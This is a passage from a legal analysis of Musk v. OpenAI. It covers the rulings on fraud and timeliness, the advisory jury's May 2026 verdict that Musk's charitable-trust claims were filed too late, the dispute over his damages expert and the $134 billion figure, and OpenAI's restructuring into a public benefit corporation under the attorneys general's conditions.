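Fraud requires a false statement of fact. A promise about the future can qualify because California law treats it as a statement that the speaker intends to keep it, which is false if the speaker has no such intention. Gonzalez Rogers held that a jury could read Brockman's notes as evidence of such a false promise.

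OpenAI had a better argument on reliance, the requirement that Musk believed the assurances and acted on them. Musk had testified that in 2017 he "started to suspect that he was being swindled", and he stopped his $5 million quarterly gifts. OpenAI argued that Musk could not have relied on people he suspected of swindling him.

Gonzalez Rogers answered that suspicion did not prove knowledge. Altman and Brockman had reassured Musk after he voiced his doubts. He testified that he agreed to keep paying once he understood that OpenAI would continue as an open-source nonprofit, and he gave just under $10 million in rent after leaving the board. She left a jury to decide whether he had believed their reassurances and whether that was reasonable. The constructive fraud claim depended on the trust claim, so it survived too.

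### The claims against Microsoft

Musk had three claims left against Microsoft, and the judge rejected two in the same order. The interference claim failed because it depended on the implied contract claim he had dropped. The unjust enrichment claim failed because he had given his money to OpenAI and had no evidence that Microsoft had received anything directly from him. Losing that claim made little difference, since he admitted that it used the same evidence and sought the same relief as his remaining claim, that Microsoft had assisted a breach. If he proved that claim, he could still ask for Microsoft's gains as a remedy.

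The remaining claim, aiding and abetting a breach of fiduciary duty, requires actual knowledge of the specific wrong. Suspecting that "something fishy was going on" is not enough, according to a case Gonzalez Rogers quoted, but a plaintiff may prove knowledge with circumstantial evidence. She thought Musk had "considerable evidence", including Kevin Scott's 2018 email about the donors and notes of an October 2020 meeting of Microsoft executives. The executives did not want "to get caught up in something" because "we are effectively owning" what she understood to be OpenAI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said at the meeting that the company needed to think through Musk's view of "closed openai". In 2022 Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft that aimed, in part, to remove the nonprofit from formal control "to mitigate private benefit risk".

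Microsoft replied that no witness had described anyone informing Microsoft of a duty to Musk. OpenAI's application for tax exemption mentioned no agreement with him, and OpenAI had stated in each investment contract that the deal would not breach any obligation to a third party. Gonzalez Rogers said this evidence contradicted Musk's account but did not negate his evidence.

Her ruling was right for that stage, though the evidence was not strong. Scott wrote his email 16 months before Microsoft first invested. In it he wondered what donors knew, which does not show he knew that OpenAI owed them a legal duty. The 2020 notes are more relevant but cryptic. They also weaken Musk's argument that he sued in time, because Nadella was considering a complaint that Musk had already made in public.

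### Counting back from August 2024

In California, the three-year limit for fraud claims starts when the plaintiff discovers the facts or has enough warning that he should have investigated ("inquiry notice"). Breach of charitable trust also had a three-year limit, according to FindLaw's article on the verdict. The limit for unjust enrichment was two years because Musk based that claim on an implied agreement, not on fraud.

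Musk filed the federal suit on 5 August 2024. A claim with a three-year limit was too late if he knew or should have known of the wrong before 5 August 2021. For a claim with a two-year limit, the cutoff was 5 August 2022.

| Date | What happened | Distance from the three-year cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Musk suspects that he is "being swindled" | More than three and a half years before |
| 31 August 2018 | Altman sends him draft terms for the for-profit, OpenAI LP; Musk does not reply | Almost three years before |
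| March 2019 | Altman sends a draft of the capped-profit announcement, then OpenAI publishes it | Almost two and a half years before |
| July 2019 | Microsoft announces its $1 billion investment | About two years before |
| September 2020 | Musk makes his last payment and writes that OpenAI is "essentially captured by Microsoft" | Almost eleven months before |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion more | About seventeen months after |

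Only the 2023 deal falls within the time limits, and it falls within both. Musk therefore needed to show that he had not learned enough from earlier events to start the limits running.

Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and concealed how much. He called its public statements "bare bones" and the cap on investors' profits "illusory". Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told him the size of the cap or told him that substantially all of the nonprofit's assets had moved. At trial, Musk said he made the discovery in late 2022, not in 2023 as he had said before, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). Either date would have made his claims timely.

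The concealment argument is stronger for Musk's alleged condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit than for his alleged condition that it be open. A donor who read the 2019 announcement could have thought that a capped-profit subsidiary under a nonprofit's control still met the first condition. It is harder to explain why Musk did not know by September 2020 that OpenAI had stopped being open. That month, he responded to reports that Microsoft had an exclusive license to GPT-3, one of OpenAI's language models, by writing that this seemed "like the opposite of open".

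Even on nonprofit status, Musk did not need to know everything for the limitations period to begin. In March 2019, he had read enough to ask Altman to make clear that Musk had "no financial interest in the for-profit arm". People close to him also received information about OpenAI's plans. Musk could not have known what Brockman's notes said before the lawsuit, but this could not help him much because by 2019 he did not need the notes to learn that OpenAI had created a for-profit.

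In January, Gonzalez Rogers declined to decide whether Musk had sued in time. She cited a precedent that a party seeking summary judgment on notice of fraud has an "extremely difficult burden", and she found real disputes about when Musk discovered, or should have discovered, the alleged wrongdoing. Her timeliness rulings covered the fraud and unjust enrichment claims. OpenAI had challenged the charitable trust claim on standing and purpose, so she did not need to decide in the January order whether that claim was timely.

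The verdict form set the cut-off at August 2021 for every defendant except Microsoft, whose cut-off was November 2021, according to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026). Microsoft's date was later because Musk did not sue it until 14 November 2024. MLex's summary gives no separate 2022 date for unjust enrichment, but a finding that Musk had notice before August 2021 would defeat that claim too.

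### A narrower case and an advisory jury

On 24 April 2026, three days before jury selection, Gonzalez Rogers granted Musk's request to drop his fraud claims to "streamline" the case. Fortune (2026) counted two remaining claims out of the original 26: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The claim that Microsoft had assisted the breach also went to trial.

Musk may have dropped his fraud claims because he would have had to prove that he believed the assurances, and his own testimony about feeling swindled made that difficult. But in doing so he gave up the claims for which Brockman's notes were the most direct evidence.

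Gonzalez Rogers also divided the trial into liability and remedies, although she had earlier indicated that she would not, and made the jury advisory, according to the Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*. She probably used an advisory jury because Musk was claiming breach of trust, which judges have historically decided themselves. The right to a binding jury verdict in federal court covers claims traditionally remedied by damages, such as fraud, but the federal rules allow judges to ask a jury for advice on claims they decide themselves.

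On 27 April, Gonzalez Rogers and the lawyers questioned a pool of 40 people for five hours and seated nine, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Jurors ‘Rose Up to the Plate,’ Judge Seats Nine* (2026). Musk testified first. His lawyers showed the jury a 2015 exchange in which Altman asked him for $30 million over five years. Musk replied that governance was "critical" because he did not want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction". His lawyers also told jurors that Brockman's stake in the for-profit was worth $30 billion, and pointed to the board's brief removal of Altman in November 2023 as evidence of dishonesty.

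The defendants again questioned Musk's motives and argued that he had attached no specific conditions to his donations. They added that OpenAI had spent the donations years before the deadline. Nadella testified that Musk had never complained to him that Microsoft's investments broke any commitment.

### AI safety kept out

Each side wanted to accuse the other of caring too little about the dangers of AI. Gonzalez Rogers repeatedly stopped them from offering evidence on this, and when jurors asked about AI safety, she would not let the lawyers respond. Musk's side called Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for his warnings about advanced AI, but she ruled that the risk of human extinction was outside the scope of his testimony.

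Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that a court might one day hear a case about AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial". With the jury out of the room, she called the trial "a gigantic irony" because Musk was warning about a for-profit OpenAI while building a for-profit AI company "in the exact space", according to Law360.

The exclusion followed from the claims, because whether OpenAI broke the terms of a gift does not depend on how dangerous its technology is. Testimony about extinction could also easily have distracted jurors from the documents. The exclusion left out part of Musk's story, since the founders had described safety as a "first-class requirement" in 2015, but safety was not among the terms he said he had attached to his gifts.

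### The verdict

On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that both claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had been filed too late. They answered two of the eight questions on the form, according to MLex's *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026). They did not decide whether Microsoft had assisted a breach, or consider OpenAI's "unclean hands" defense that Musk had forfeited any remedy by trying to hire away its employees for a rival business.

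Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claims from the bench, including the one against Microsoft, and said she would issue a short written ruling. "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict," she said, according to Michigan Public (2026). She also said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding.

Her dismissal is consistent with her January ruling. On summary judgment she had to read the evidence in the light most favorable to Musk and ask whether a reasonable jury could accept his account. At trial the jurors heard the witnesses and could decide whom to believe. She had found in January that the date of Musk's discovery was open to dispute, and in May the jury resolved that dispute against him.

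Nobody decided whether Musk's gifts had created a trust or whether OpenAI had broken one. MLex's summary overstates the verdict as a finding that the defendants "did not breach" the trust. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) is more accurate. FindLaw's article is also slightly imprecise in saying the jury concluded that Musk knew OpenAI "was no longer a nonprofit organization". The nonprofit still existed, and the question was when he had notice of the alleged breach.

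Musk said the judge and jury had ruled "just on a calendar technicality". He said anyone following the case could see that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity", and that the only question was "WHEN they did it!" The defense had argued in closing that Musk waited too long to sue and was attacking conduct he had engaged in himself, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

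Musk is right that the verdict did not clear OpenAI of breaking its commitments. But it was more than a "technicality", because the jurors had to judge what he knew, and they rejected his account. The deadline also had a practical purpose here. By the time Musk sued, OpenAI had long since spent his money, and Microsoft had committed billions to the structure he wanted a court to undo.

### The judgment and the appeal

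Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, because the ruling set "a precedent to loot charities". His lawyers were preparing the appeal by 26 May (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*). On the day of the verdict, Gonzalez Rogers had suggested that he might have difficulty winning an appeal (Fortune, 2026). Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and when Musk had notice is largely a question of fact. He would have a better chance if he showed that she had misstated the legal test for notice or wrongly excluded evidence about it.

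Shari Diamond, who studies juries at Northwestern University, said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that using an advisory jury helps a trial's outcome look legitimate, but that the jury's verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. The appeals court reviews the judge's decision, and federal rules require a judge who uses an advisory jury to state her own findings of fact and conclusions of law. Her written ruling therefore matters more on appeal than the verdict form does.

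The unresolved claims could also delay an appeal. A party usually cannot appeal a decision on some claims while others in the same case remain open, unless the judge enters a separate final judgment on the claims she has decided. It is unclear whether Gonzalez Rogers has done so, or how far Musk's appeal has progressed.

That summer she appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge in Alabama, to mediate the antitrust claims she had put on hold, any counterclaims and "all claims that have not reached Final Judgment", according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). Swift and Wilts (2026) reported in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that by 10 July Musk had also won an order that could lead to a hearing of his antitrust claims. They doubted that the claims would get far, given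 the judge's skepticism and the defense Microsoft had presented at trial.

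## What the court could have ordered, and how OpenAI restructured meanwhile

The verdict came on 18 May 2026, before Gonzalez Rogers had to choose a remedy. Musk had sought up to $134 billion for himself in January, but in April he said he wanted nothing for himself and asked her to turn OpenAI back into a charity.

### The sum in the filings

Musk's first notice of remedies, filed on 16 January 2026, asked for disgorgement, an order that makes a wrongdoer give up its gains even if they exceed the victim's loss. He sought $65.50 billion to $109.43 billion from OpenAI and $13.30 billion to $25.06 billion from Microsoft, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *The Trial of the Century* (2026). He named no sum for Altman or Brockman. He also sought punitive damages and an injunction.

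The two ranges add up to between $78.8 billion and $134.5 billion, which explains the headline figure in RTÉ's *Musk seeks up to $134 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft*. TechCentral.ie's *Elon Musk demands Sam Altman's resignation in escalating legal battle with OpenAI* (2026) gives a higher total, "more than $150bn", and $180 billion has also circulated. Neither matches the January figures, and Musk's April notice contains no dollar sum.

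### From $38 million to $134 billion

The figures came from C. Paul Wazzan, a financial economist and Musk's only damages expert. OpenAI (2026) said in a filing of 10 April that Wazzan multiplied the for-profit company's current value by the nonprofit's share of that company. He then multiplied the result by the portion of the nonprofit's value that he credited to Musk, which he put at 50% to 75%.

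If the for-profit was worth $500 billion, the nonprofit's 26.2% stake was worth $131 billion, and half of that is $65.5 billion, the lowest figure. The highest figure, which uses 75% instead of half, implies a company worth about $557 billion. Wazzan applied the same 26.2% and the same 50% to 75% to Microsoft's gains from investing in OpenAI, which implies gains of roughly $102 billion to $128 billion.

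Musk's donations therefore affected the result only through the last percentage. Wazzan based that percentage on four factors: Musk's share of the money donated before he left in 2018, the stake proposed for him in a 2017 ownership table for a possible for-profit, his stake in xAI, and his non-monetary contributions, such as recruiting.

This method made the award depend heavily on OpenAI's valuation. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) put the company's value at $852 billion in May. With an unchanged 26.2% stake, the same calculation would have given an award of $112 billion to $167 billion from OpenAI alone, even though Musk had contributed nothing more.

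### Whether the expert could testify

OpenAI and Microsoft asked the judge to exclude the 50% to 75% estimate and everything that depended on it. They set out their objections in OpenAI's *Defendants' Reply in Support of Motion to Exclude Opinions 3 Through 6* (2026).

They first accused Wazzan of choosing convenient evidence. He had listed Musk's stakes in five companies but used only the largest, in xAI, and did not know how much Musk had invested there. He treated early donations as more valuable than later ones without citing a study. The 2017 table concerned a company the founders never created, and it assumed Musk would invest $100 million in it.

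The defendants also said nobody could check how the four factors produced the range. When asked how much of it came from donations and how much from other help, Wazzan answered, "All of it is attributed to all of it." He had written that he needed to compare Musk's contributions with other people's, but he did not calculate a share for Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, other donors or employees. He credited Musk with recruiting the researcher Durk Kingma, then admitted at his deposition that he did not know who Kingma was.

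Microsoft separately objected that Wazzan had counted some gains twice by adding part of its stake to his calculation for OpenAI, which he said already measured Musk's share of the gains. It also objected that he had not examined how Microsoft's own conduct produced its profits.

At a hearing on 13 March, Gonzalez Rogers suggested that Wazzan was taking "numbers out of the air", according to Capacity's *$134bn OpenAI lawsuit backfires* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's Ketamine Use Can't Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial* (2026) quotes her calling his report "not particularly persuasive", but she let him testify.

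She explained why on 25 March in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She had to decide whether Wazzan's method was reliable enough to admit, not whether she agreed with its result. The lack of an established method did not disqualify him, because valuing a Silicon Valley startup involves unusual factors and Musk's claims were relatively novel. The complaint about selective evidence affected how much weight his testimony deserved. A damages expert may also assume that the defendants are liable and leave the proof to other witnesses.

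On Microsoft, she reasoned that someone who assists a wrong can be liable for the wrong itself, so Wazzan did not have to isolate the profits from Microsoft's own acts. The jury could decide which investments, if any, had caused harm. She left the question of double counting until after the trial and said Musk could not recover the same money twice.

Her ruling dealt better with the novelty of Wazzan's method than with its missing steps. She wrote that his report explained how the factors led to the range, and that the record contradicted the claim that he had made no comparison with others. But while a share of donations can be compared with other donors' shares, he gave no figure for anyone else's work. The defendants cited her 2022 decision to exclude an expert in litigation over Apple's App Store for choosing a few convenient data points, but she did not discuss it. Letting Wazzan testify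 carried less risk than in an ordinary jury trial, because she had already said the jury's view on money would probably be only advisory.

A more basic problem was that Musk was asking a charity to pay him on the grounds that it had strayed from its charitable purpose. Wazzan testified that all the gains he had calculated for OpenAI belonged to the nonprofit. Lawyers for the companies said Musk wanted up to 2,900 times what he had put in, which is consistent with the top figure for OpenAI alone.

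### Musk gives up the money

On 7 April, less than three weeks before jury selection, Musk (2026), in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, said he would not seek any remedy that benefited him personally. He listed five orders that he would ask the judge to make after a verdict in his favor:

- OpenAI and its for-profit arm would have to honor the founding commitments to safety and open research, under the court's continuing supervision.
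- Altman would lose his seat on the nonprofit's board, and both he and Brockman would lose their posts as officers of the for-profit.
- Altman and Brockman would give the charity their equity and other personal gains.
- Everyone else who had profited improperly, including Microsoft, would return those gains to the charity.
- OpenAI would reverse its for-profit restructuring, which Musk called the most fundamental of the five.

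A day earlier, OpenAI had asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026).

OpenAI called the new notice a "legal ambush", although Musk had reserved the right in January to seek an injunction after trial. When OpenAI asked him to specify what he wanted, he declined. On 13 March Gonzalez Rogers asked Musk's lawyer whether he was seeking the same kind of remedy on all four claims and no other, and the lawyer did not mention any of these orders.

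OpenAI then argued that Musk could not recover money for the nonprofit, because the judge had already rejected his attempt to sue on its behalf. This objection is less convincing for the charitable trust claim, because the judge had accepted that Musk could sue as the settlor, and a person enforcing a trust normally asks for the property to be returned to the trust. Section 5142 of California's Corporations Code, which Musk cited, also allows someone with standing to "enjoin, correct, obtain damages for" a breach.

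The change made most of Wazzan's work useless. Up to $109 billion of his total was the nonprofit's own gain, and a court would achieve nothing by taking money from the nonprofit and giving it back. He had calculated no gains for Altman, Brockman or the employees' investment vehicle, so only his Microsoft figure still fit the request. Even so, Bloomberg Government reported in May that Musk wanted as much as $134 billion for the nonprofit.

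Musk's request to remove Altman from the board faced a clearer legal obstacle. OpenAI pointed out that California law lets only a director, a sufficient number of members or the attorney general ask a court to remove a charity's director. Musk was none of these, and the attorney general had brought both cases Musk cited in support, one of which ended in a settlement.

### Unwinding a finished deal

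The restructuring closed on 28 October 2025, six months before the trial. OpenAI said that reversing it would upset the plans of many people who had relied on it, and that Musk had known the terms since September but had neither tried to stop the deal nor amended his complaint. Musk's nonprofit expert, David Schizer, said at his deposition that his "concern is not this [2025] transaction itself" but the earlier ones.

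Musk cited a federal appeals decision that upheld the reversal of a merger, in a lawsuit filed four years after the merger closed. The decision shows that six months is not too long in principle, but it was an antitrust case, and Musk offered no example of a donor undoing a charity's restructuring. Schizer's answer also points to a practical difficulty. Reversing only the 2025 deal would have restored the capped-profit structure that Musk had originally complained about. Making OpenAI an ordinary charity again would have meant undoing transactions back to 2019, along with Microsoft's investments.

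Gonzalez Rogers never said whether she would reverse a completed restructuring. In March 2025, she wrote that "preventing or remedying breach would be in the public interest" if a trust existed. "Remedying" could include undoing a deal, but she wrote this before the October 2025 transaction. At the March 2026 conference, she asked whether Musk would raise that transaction at trial. His lawyer Steven Molo said he would mention that it had happened but not go into much detail.

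Gonzalez Rogers always had the authority to decide on the injunction, the removals and the unwinding, because they are equitable remedies, which judges grant at their discretion. Musk had argued that disgorgement belonged to the jury, since he was seeking money for a benefit the defendants had received from him. Her April decision to split the trial left disgorgement to her as well, because she would decide the remedies phase without the jury's input, according to Local News Matters. She had already called punitive damages "unlikely" in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026).

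ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported that by closing arguments Judge Gonzalez Rogers still had not ruled on how far Musk could pursue the non-monetary orders. The Daily Journal's *Remedies phase in OpenAI charitable trust trial begins Monday* (2026) reported that the remedies phase was due to open on 18 May, while the jurors deliberated. The jurors' verdict that day made the remedies phase unnecessary.

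### How OpenAI changed its structure

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would hold shares but no longer have control. On 5 May 2025 it revised the plan so that the nonprofit would keep control of the public benefit corporation. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said the same day that the lawsuit would continue.

The new company, OpenAI Group PBC, was formed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% and Microsoft about 27%, with employees and other investors holding the rest. Despite its minority stake, the foundation controls the company through its power to appoint and remove directors. The deal also replaced the old caps on investors' returns with ordinary shares, so the nonprofit gave up its claim to returns above the caps. Keeping the nonprofit in control answered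 one objection to the original plan but left open whether 26% was fair compensation for what the charity gave up.

The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, had power over the deal because they supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, attached conditions to her decision not to object. The company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt a model's release, and OpenAI must give her office advance notice of significant governance changes. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, obtained similar commitments in a memorandum of understanding, and OpenAI promised him it would stay in the state.

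OpenAI told the court that the attorneys general of Delaware and California had "approved" the restructuring. Gonzalez Rogers wrote only that neither had objected, which is more accurate. Delaware issued a letter of non-objection, and California's memorandum states that it has "no impact on any other case". At Musk's request, she barred OpenAI from telling jurors what the attorneys general had decided, because no one from either office would be there to answer questions. OpenAI's witnesses could say only that negotiations had taken place. Molo, arguing for that ruling, told her that the attorneys general had "nothing to do with the issues in the case", but three weeks later Musk asked her to undo the restructuring they had reviewed.

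Bonta had also declined to help Musk sue. Musk and Zilis had asked him for relator status, which is permission to bring a case in the state's name, and invited him to join as a plaintiff. In April 2025 his office refused to join, saying it did not see how the suit served the public interest, according to Reuters. Bonta was conducting his own review of OpenAI's plan, so the refusal was not an endorsement of it.

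### The outside briefs

Several groups that were not parties to the case filed amicus briefs. In December 2024, Encode, a youth-led AI policy group, filed one supporting Musk's request for an injunction. It argued that OpenAI was legally bound to put safety and the public first, and that a public benefit corporation would only have to balance those aims against shareholders' interests. Jennings filed a brief the same month that took neither side. She told the court she was reviewing the plan and could act if it betrayed the charity's purpose.

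In January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department commented on the antitrust claims but not on OpenAI's mission. They argued that a claim over shared board members does not automatically end when a director resigns. Gonzalez Rogers still dismissed that claim in March.

Twelve former OpenAI employees, represented by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, asked the court to hear them in April 2025. They said the nonprofit's control was essential to the mission and that OpenAI had used it to recruit people like them, so removing it would break a promise to staff as well as to the public. One of them called Altman "a person of low integrity", according to *Fortune*.

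Gonzalez Rogers cited none of these briefs in her March 2025 order or her January 2026 ruling, and it is unclear whether she formally accepted the former employees' brief. Their account would have been of limited use on the main question before her, because OpenAI's promises to its staff are weak evidence of the terms Musk attached to his donations. The account was more relevant to the attorneys general, who enforce a charity's duties to the public.

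### Did her order change OpenAI's plan?

OpenAI gave up its plan to end nonprofit control two months after Gonzalez Rogers's order of 4 March 2025, which may have influenced the decision. She had refused to stop the conversion, but she had also warned of the "potential for harm if a conversion contrary to law occurred" and offered a trial that autumn. A company seeking investors had reason to take this seriously.

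The timing fits less well on a closer look. On 9 April, five weeks after the order, OpenAI was still defending its plan in court, saying that the nonprofit would survive and be "one of the best-resourced in history". This promised the nonprofit money but not control. The threat of an early trial had also receded by then, because on 4 April Gonzalez Rogers had set the trial for March 2026.

OpenAI gave a different explanation in May, saying it had decided to keep the nonprofit in control after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the attorneys general's offices. That statement alone is weak evidence, because the company had an obvious interest in not crediting Musk's lawsuit. But it fits what the attorneys general could do. They could go to court to block the deal without first proving that Musk's gifts had created a trust, and their October conditions made nonprofit control binding.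 In late April, a group of former employees, academics and others had also publicly urged them to stop the original plan.

The order may still have had an indirect effect, since the attorneys general could have cited her finding on the public interest in their negotiations with OpenAI, but no public record shows that they did. Their own pressure is the better-supported explanation, because the evidence for the order's influence is mostly that it came first.
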